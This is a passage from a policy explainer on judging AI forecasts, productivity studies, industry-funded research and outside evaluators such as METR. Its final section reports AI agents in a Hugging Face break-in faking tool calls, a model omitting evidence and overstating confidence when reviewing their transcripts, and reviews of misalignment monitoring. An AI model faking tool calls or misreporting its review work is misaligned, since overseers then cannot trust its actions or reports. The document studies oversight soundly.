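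The group's forecasts have changed a lot since then. During 2025, the predicted dates moved later. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little change and said they felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made the shift to 2027 described earlier.

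They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI caused a 1.7-fold acceleration. Three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4% even in their model's most aggressive forecast.

A calibrated forecaster should see a surprise this large less than once in 25 times, so it suggests that the August forecasts were too confident but doesn't prove it. The surprise is also estimated rather than observed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of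 the evidence METR found most informative. So officials who rely on the November update are relying partly on data they can't see, from a company with a stake in how fast people think it is moving.

A scoring system should reward people for changing a forecast in response to evidence, without letting them erase their earlier views. One way is to average the penalty over every day that a question is open. If the daily penalty is the squared error, someone who says 20% for 200 days and 90% for the last 100 before the event happens gets an average penalty of (200 × 0.64 + 100 × 0.01) ÷ 300 = 0.43, compared with 0.01 for someone who says 90% throughout.

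### Reports about the present

People can be as wrong about how much AI helps them now as about what it will do next year. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

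| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers' estimate was about 40 percentage points off, even though they had just done the work. They had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and METR paid them $150 an hour whatever the result. The experts, who knew the study's design, were also wrong. If a company's engineers tell a committee that AI has made them 20% faster, they may sincerely believe it and still be slower.

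The result applies to the group studied and to the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues warned that it didn't show that AI was useless in other settings or that later models wouldn't help. The 95% confidence interval was also wide, from 2% to 39% more time.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. AI now appeared to reduce task time by 18% for the original participants and by 4% for the new ones, though both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because AI had become too popular. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore probably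 missed the largest time savings. Lower pay, at $50 an hour, may also have discouraged people from taking part.

An outside reanalysis can't fully correct for this, because the missing tasks aren't in the data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected large savings. The programmers could apparently tell to some extent where AI would help, even if they estimated the amount poorly.

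In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

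METR has since found a way to avoid asking people to work without AI. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot compares two AI models on one task, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with either model than without AI. But it suggests that an official who quotes the 2025 slowdown to describe AI in December 2026 is using an outdated measurement.

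Companies could easily keep better records. METR recommends that AI developers survey managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work, and ask about value instead of speed. A committee could ask for those surveys along with any internal measurements of the same teams. The difference between the survey answers and the measurements would show how far to discount the next survey.

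### When the answer comes too late

Policymakers can't wait until 2100 to score forecasts of catastrophe by that year. Two methods are meant to reward honest answers before the outcome is known.

In *reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters predict the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters, and score higher the closer they come. If the two groups can't communicate and everyone expects the others to think hard about the question, the best way to predict their answer is to think hard about it too. But the method works badly for extracting private information, because forecasters are penalized for using evidence the other group lacks. A researcher who has seen alarming test results and believes the risk is 20% scores best by reporting 2% if she expects the other group's median to be 2%. The method suits questions on which everyone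 has the same evidence.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, is better suited to that. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. One part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, and the other rewards accurate predictions. Suppose a regulator asks a company's staff whether they have seen a model evade monitoring, and 30% say yes when the typical prediction was 10%. On the first part, each "yes" scores log(30/10), or about 1.1 using natural logarithms, and each "no" scores log(70/90), or about −0.25. Honesty raises a person's expected score because people who have seen something tend to think it is more common than others do. Someone who has seen a model evade monitoring should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than predicted.

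This method requires many respondents who don't coordinate, and a reward large enough to matter. Staff with millions of dollars in shares may not care about a small prize, and a company could tell all its staff to say no. The method also elicits only what people believe, so it doesn't correct honest mistakes.

### Forecasts that change the policy they predict

A warning can prevent the event it predicts. If a developer forecasts a 60% chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack by 2028, and the government responds by strengthening its networks, the attack may never happen. If it doesn't, the developer receives a penalty of 0.36, even though the warning may have been useful and accurate.

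Forecasters can avoid this by giving one probability for each policy. The developer might say 60% if the government does nothing and 15% if it acts, and the judge scores only the forecast for the policy that the government chooses. The November update of "AI 2027" is partly conditional in this way, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The update would need to define "substantial" in advance. It estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay barely matters, but others might disagree.

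Conditional forecasts give interested parties a new way to cheat. A company that opposes a testing rule can predict that it would bankrupt half the industry. If legislators believe this and drop the rule, nobody can score the prediction. In theory, the government can prevent this by sometimes deciding at random whether to adopt a rule, so that any forecast might be tested. No legislature will decide a national law by lottery, but a regulator could randomly choose which developers face a new reporting requirement in its first year, then compare the costs they report with the costs they predicted. The comparison would be rough because there are only a few large developers. Companies that dislike the rule might also overstate their costs, so the regulator should audit the figures.

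Anthropic's staff have made a forecast that is still unresolved. *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reported that 91% of the staff who answered the company's August survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults, though the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The survey percentages are shares of people, not probabilities, so someone who thought it 51% likely counts the same as someone who was certain. Anthropic could ask the same people for probabilities, name a panel to decide what counts as Nobel-level, and add questions that can be answered by the end of 2027.

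## What academic independence provides and where it stops

A panel that decides whether AI has made a Nobel-level discovery would probably consist of professors. Committees like academic witnesses because a university pays their salaries, so they can usually criticise a company without losing their jobs. But research on advanced AI also requires grants, computing power, something to study and the freedom to publish, and companies often control some of these.

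### Four parts of independence

An official can split a researcher's independence into four parts and ask about each one separately.

| Part | What to ask | How someone can seem independent and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Who paid for this study, and for your other work in the past five years? | A university pays the professor, but a company pays for the laboratory |
| Data | Could you repeat the analysis without the company's help? | The company's staff run the numbers and pass on the totals |
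| Publication | Could anyone have stopped this study, delayed it or kept part of it secret? | The sponsor can't touch the results but can refuse a study design |
| Careers | Where have you and your students worked, and where do you hope to work next? | A professor with a permanent post has students who want jobs at the company |

A professor can be independent of a company in one way and dependent on it in another. Suppose one professor refuses all company money but studies a social network using totals that the network's staff calculate. Another takes a company grant and uses it to test an open-weight model that anyone can download. An official who asks only about funding will prefer the first professor, although outsiders can check only the second one's results.

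Career concerns matter most for younger researchers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) repeats an older estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. A student who co-writes a paper criticizing a company may care how the company reacts, even if their tenured co-author does not.

### What sponsorship does to results

The best evidence on how funding affects research comes from medicine, where companies and public bodies have both paid for many trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, pooled papers that compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials.

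| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference.

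By the usual measures, the sponsored studies were run about as well as the others. Cochrane found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, or hiding who received which treatment. An official who checks only a study's methods could therefore miss the bias. A sponsor can get a good result honestly by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by paying only for trials it expects to succeed. Some of the gap in results may also exist because companies sponsor better products. Cochrane rated the evidence on whether products work as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

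Newer trials show a similar pattern. Among 409 heavily cited trials from 2019 to 2022 with industry funding, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*.

Company funding can also bias a field's overall findings without changing what any researcher finds. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies may support scientists whose topics and methods already tend to produce findings that suit them. Suppose 50 researchers use a method that finds harm in 20% of studies and another 50 use a method that finds it in 60%. If each publishes one study a year, 40% of studies find harm. If a company then funds only the first group, allowing each of its members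 to publish three studies a year, the share that finds harm falls to 30%, although every researcher is as honest as before.

### How close AI researchers are to industry

Studies of AI research have mostly counted ties to industry, which is easier than measuring how those ties affect results. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that companies funded 0.6% of papers at top AI conferences in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, the last year it covered. Funding is only one kind of tie. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 27.65% of papers on language processing from those years had at least one author who worked in industry. About nine in ten of these also had authors from outside industry, and only 2.68% of all papers came from industry authors alone.

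Collaboration has also become more common. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that joint papers had grown in number and as a share of all papers at leading conferences since 2017 and 2018. The most frequent industry participants were Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and the Chinese company Alibaba, so the practice isn't limited to the United States.

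The two sides differ more in computing power. AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explains that the leading models are too large and expensive for universities to develop. An academic who wants to study one has to use whatever version the developer makes available.

Social media research offers a warning, because companies there have controlled the data for longer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for recent funding, employment or joint work linking the 1,210 authors to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. In 49% of the papers, they found ties that the journals' rules would require authors to disclose, but only 20% of all the papers revealed a tie to readers. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had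 one of these ties.

Editors and reviewers had ties too. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had one with a recent tie, and the tie did not appear in any of the published papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of all the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie.

That doesn't mean companies shaped 80% of the research. A researcher who wrote one paper with a Microsoft employee four years ago can count as tied, even in a study of X. The estimate for anonymous reviewers also relies on 82 who agreed to be named. But public records miss a lot. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, public data revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

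The ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Companies may have drawn researchers towards studying users' mistakes, or funded people who already preferred that subject. Either way, a legislator would want to know about this pattern, because the literature will contain more about what users do wrong than about what the platform does.

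### The Meta election studies

In 2020 researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, proposed a joint project with academics on how the two platforms affected that year's US presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team, with 15 other core members. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* sets out the main terms. The academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only if it was illegal, infeasible or a threat to privacy. Meta couldn't censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text.

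The project had other safeguards. The academics took no money from Meta, although Meta paid for the research. They registered their plans in advance, and Meta employees outside the research team weren't supposed to learn the results until shortly before publication. The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he watched more than 500 hours of meetings, held 41 interviews and read drafts, emails and reviews.

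The first four papers appeared in July 2023. One described what American users saw and found that 97% of the political news links that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false had more conservative than liberal viewers. The other three reported experiments on users who had agreed to take part. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) and *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reported further experiments from the same election.

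| Change to people's feeds | Published | Effect on what they saw | Effect on what they thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, with no ranking by algorithm | 2023 | On Facebook, 68.8% more untrustworthy content and 43% less uncivil content | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| No reshared posts (Facebook) | 2023 | Political news fell by more than half | News knowledge fell; no significant change in polarisation |
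| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources (Facebook) | 2023 | Less like-minded content | No measurable change in polarisation or belief in false claims |
| No political advertisements for six weeks | 2026 | No political advertisements | No detectable change in knowledge, polarisation or turnout |
| Fewer posts from untrustworthy sources | 2026 | About 70% less such content | No measurable change, even among people who had seen a lot of it |

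These results support a narrower claim than "Facebook doesn't polarise people". Stroud and Tucker said they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed. Three months may have been too short, or the platforms may already have polarised people over the previous decade. An experiment that changes one person's feed also leaves that person's friends, newspapers and politicians unchanged, so it can't measure how social media affects a whole society.

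Meta described the findings more favourably. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" caused harmful polarisation. Wagner objected that no serious researcher had blamed the platforms alone. Some of the project's researchers also disagreed strongly with Clegg, according to CJR. Meta had wanted to release his statement before the papers came out but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested.

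### "Independence by permission"

In "Independence by Permission" (*Science*, 2023), Wagner concluded that the team had done rigorous, ethical and trustworthy work, but that the project was not a model for future collaborations because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) had claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

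Of the four parts of independence, the academics did best on publication and worst on data. They never had individual users' raw data on their own computers. They could check the code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. Some wanted to invent features that might reduce polarisation, but Meta refused to let them test anything that would require new engineering.

The outsiders also didn't always know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. Meta had refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have such data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used it. The researcher then explained that another of the project's papers was using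 a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing them first. This was reasonable, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, and the academics agreed. But it meant that the first headlines were good for Meta. The two experiments published in 2026 also found no effects on attitudes, which weakens the suspicion that Meta had left the damaging results for later. However, lawmakers had to wait more than five years after the election for these findings.

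### The algorithm that changed during the experiment

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, September 2024) criticised the experiment that compared a newest-first feed with Facebook's normal one between 24 September and 23 December 2020. During that period, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the normal feed, many of them to suppress false claims of voter fraud after the election. The experiment's published paper didn't report these changes.

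The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views in the algorithmic feed fell by about 24% in the period around the changes. If the changes reduced untrustworthy content in the experiment's algorithmic feed by that much throughout, without them that feed would have had only about 22% less than the chronological one (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This estimate is rough because the experiment began nearly six weeks before the election and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. It suggests that the ordinary algorithm still reduced such content, but by perhaps half as much as readers of the paper would have thought.

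Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing at the time. Meta and its academic partners both said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. *Science* editor Holden Thorp said no correction was warranted, but the journal published an editorial so that people who cited the paper would know about the problem.

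This matters even if everyone acted in good faith. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but the company, which controlled half of the comparison, hadn't registered its own. A company that wanted to look good could improve its product during a study and change it back afterwards. AI developers update their models often, so an academic who tests a chatbot over several months should ask for a fixed version or a dated list of changes.

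The critics depended on Meta too. They used a dataset that Meta supplied to researchers and had not updated since 2022. A week before the 2024 election, US Senator Markey (2024) wrote to ask the company why it hadn't launched a similar project that year.

### FrontierMath

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing AI models, and it is less useful if the models have already seen the answers. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that professional mathematicians had written for it. The problems were secret, which press reports said would stop AI companies from training on them.

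OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to much of the collection. Epoch AI first thanked OpenAI publicly in a version of the paper dated 20 December 2024, as bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out. The same day, OpenAI announced o3 and said that it had solved about a quarter of the problems, when earlier models had solved about 2%. Some contributors hadn't known who was paying. A contractor complained in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and an Epoch AI researcher replied that the contract had barred the institute from naming its funder or revealing OpenAI's access. He called this a mistake and said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

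He also mentioned a separate set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see, for independent checks. It turned out that this set didn't exist yet.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch AI said the company had agreed verbally not to. But outsiders could not check, and the mathematicians lost the chance to decide whether to help OpenAI measure its own product. They could have sincerely given a wrong answer to the question about money, because the payment came through an institute they had reason to consider neutral.

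In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish both. It later withheld from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems. When Epoch AI tested the publicly released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of FrontierMath, less than OpenAI had announced the previous December. The gap has innocent explanations, since OpenAI's result was for an earlier version that may have used more computing power. But a legislator who had heard only the December figure would have overestimated the model available to the public.

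### When distance means ignorance

An academic with no ties to industry may also not know what is happening inside it. For example, an honest professor might judge a new model from older ones without ever having seen it. If the professor endorses 60% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones, an endorsement multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1.2, hardly more than the 1.125 for the biased industry witness in the earlier example.

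The Decoder reported that 76% of respondents to a survey for the AAAI report, published in March 2025, said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with Sam Altman's statement that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view" and Dario Amodei's that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Fortune noted that such predictions help justify the vast spending on computing hardware.

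The survey doesn't neatly separate disinterested professors from people with a product to sell. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% were in corporate research and about a fifth were students. If the people who answered the AGI question had the same mix, at least 64% of the academics must have shared the majority's doubts, since everyone else could account for at most 33 of the 76 percentage points. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Only 55% answered on reasoning and 31% on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. Some insiders agreed with the majority, including Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who said that scaling up language models alone would not lead to human-level AI.

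Progress since then, including the 3-SAT algorithm and Fable 5.2's results on freelance projects, has been faster than many sceptics expected. Anyone who took the survey to mean that AI was about to stall was badly misled. These results also make it more likely that the majority was wrong, because we would expect rapid progress if current methods led to AGI.

They don't prove it wrong, because the question was about AGI, and a model that falls short on most freelance projects hasn't reached AGI by most definitions. Developers have changed their methods as well as their scale, for example by training models more heavily on problems with checkable answers and by running many of them in teams. Someone who said in 2025 that scale alone wouldn't be enough could count these changes as support, but a critic could reply that both techniques already existed then and were therefore "current approaches".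 The survey question had no deadline and no test for what counted as scaling, so it has the same defects as the executives' forecasts.

The survey also doesn't show that ignorance caused the doubts. To find out, the association could repeat the question with a date and a definition, and ask respondents whether they had used an unreleased model in the past year. If those who had used one were much less doubtful, officials would have reason to discount the others' views on this subject, though people who work with unreleased models often own shares in the company.

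Officials can ask academics questions that don't require access to a company's unreleased models. A statistician can judge whether a company's test supports its conclusion, and an economist can judge a claim about what regulation would cost. But neither can determine what an unreleased model is able to do.

### Remedies and what they cost

Public computing lets researchers work without a company's machines. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has more than 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million, or some $300 million. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on capital investment in less than four hours at their 2026 rate, so a public machine won't let universities compete with the leading developers. Governments also have to replace its chips every few years. Researchers can use such a machine to test open-weight models thoroughly and to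 repeat some published experiments on a smaller scale, but it doesn't give them access to closed models.

With pooled funding, companies contribute to a common fund and an independent board awards the grants, so no company chooses which researchers its money supports. In the example of the 100 researchers, a board that funded both groups equally would keep the share of studies finding harm at 40%. A levy of 0.01% on the four companies' planned 2026 investment would raise about $73 million a year. Companies will be less willing to give voluntarily if they can't choose the researchers, so a law would probably have to require contributions. Somebody also has to appoint the board, and a ministry that controls it may avoid funding research that would embarrass the ministry.

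Neither remedy would have given the Meta team its raw data. Just Security argues that the project showed the need for governments to require transparency instead of relying on corporate goodwill. The EU's Digital Services Act requires it of very large online platforms and search engines. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study risks to society, and the platform must supply it or persuade a regulator to change the request. Platforms can object that a request endangers security or trade secrets, and researchers have to show that they can protect people's privacy, so access can be slow and expensive. The act was not written for AI models that a developer uses only internally. Legislators who want those models studied would have to create a separate right of access for academics, with stronger security, or rely on outside evaluators under contract.

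Researchers can sometimes experiment on a platform without the company's cooperation, which lets them run studies it might have refused. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, discusses a study in *Science* in which researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X during the 2024 election campaign. They found that showing people more or less partisan hostility changed how they felt about the other party. This doesn't contradict the Meta studies, because the platform, the year and the posts that researchers moved were all different. The method works only on what users can see, and a company can block the software.

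Disclosure of ties is the least burdensome remedy, but voluntary statements are unreliable, since 42% of the papers that declared "no competing interests" had ties. The US House of Representatives already requires outside witnesses to list related federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not grants from companies. It could also require them to list company funding, computing credits, shares, consulting and joint papers from the past five years, along with any contract that limits what they may say. Universities would have to keep better records, and some witnesses would decline to appear.

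A committee can use the list to choose a second witness, such as a researcher with no tie to the same company, and to decide which of the first witness's claims that person should check. It shouldn't use the list to exclude people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that researchers with six or more social media papers in the top journals almost always had a tie, so a ban would remove most of those who know the subject best.

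## Outside evaluators who are given access

Universities can rarely study a model that its developer uses only internally. Most independent evidence about such models comes from specialist evaluators to whom the developer has given access. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both took on *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with access to a company's staff, systems or documents comparable to an employee's. They can see much more than university researchers can, but the company still chooses them and can end the arrangement.

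### What each level of access can confirm

| Access | What the evaluator gets | A claim it can confirm | A claim it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | What any customer can buy | "The released model can do this" | "No user could make it do worse" |
| Special interface | A model before release, often with its written reasoning visible or some safeguards off | "The new model fails these tests" | "This is the most it can do" |
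| Model internals | The weights, with permission to retrain the model or examine its workings | "Retraining by these methods didn't bring out a hidden ability" | "Our staff use it safely" |
| Staff and documents | Interviews, logs and internal reports | "Our published results match our internal ones" | "Nothing happened that we failed to record" |

An evaluator may have one kind of access without the others, such as internal documents but not the model's weights. METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face break-in, has worked under several arrangements. In June 2026, it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an interface on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR 2026). The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, so the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of its abilities.

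For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to test the model. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had ten business days for testing, and it warned that the work was not meant to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess alignment. In both cases Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. A legislator who hears that "METR tested the model" should ask what the testing covered and how much METR relied on information from Anthropic.

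Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR (2026) told its supporters in June that this access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

Internal documents can also reveal mistakes that can't be seen in a published summary. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

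A more important discrepancy concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic told the public "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording may have been literally true, but only readers of both versions could see how much doubt it left out.

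Even an evaluator with access to staff and documents can't be sure the records are complete. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face break-in, which they estimated involved about 700 AI agents. They made some of their major findings only after OpenAI supplied fuller data.

The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol to help examine them. The model repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Evaluators can limit this problem by reading a random sample themselves. At least 96 of the transcripts contained a successful faked tool call (a command to another program). Someone who read 40 random transcripts would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one, if they recognised it.

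### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team.

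Anthropic can require narrow redactions. METR may disclose that the company has done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They are METR, the safety laboratory Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each agreed on a scope with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

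Delaying a finding can do as much damage as redacting it, because a warning about a model is of little use once a stronger model has replaced it. A regulator could require immediate access to the full findings, even if the public has to wait. Separate scopes can also leave gaps, so a committee should ask OpenAI which subjects none of the four covers.

Anthropic has likened its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have a legal right to be there. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could withdraw all of METR's authority at will, that METR has too few staff and that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that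 rules like those for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

The complaint about staffing has some support. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks to study how fast the company was improving its models. They held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for free, mostly for analysing data.

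METR refuses payment but still depends on companies for access, and a company can replace an evaluator it finds too critical. The dismissals at OpenAI may have made employees more careful about what they tell evaluators, which is another reason to interview randomly chosen staff in private.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argued that the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment in its models was low as of July. The argument has several parts. Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it had failed to notice was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop many kinds of harm. (The report also contains a review of this assessment by Claude, which nobody should count as an outside opinion.)

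Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that existing methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

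METR did this work under older terms than the embedded team's. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR's reason for agreeing affects how long officials can rely on its verdict. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable successor trained in the same way might be safe too. But if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the verdict becomes less reassuring as capabilities improve. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after METR published its review of the July models, so an official who quoted the review in December as evidence that Anthropic's current models were safe would be misusing it.

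METR reached similarly mixed verdicts before and after. In May it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

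In three reviews, METR accepted the company's conclusion on overall risk but criticised its evidence or added a warning. The risk may have been low each time. An evaluator who depends on access may also find it easier to criticise an argument than to reject its conclusion. The reviews alone can't show which explanation is right.

### What to infer when the evidence is secret

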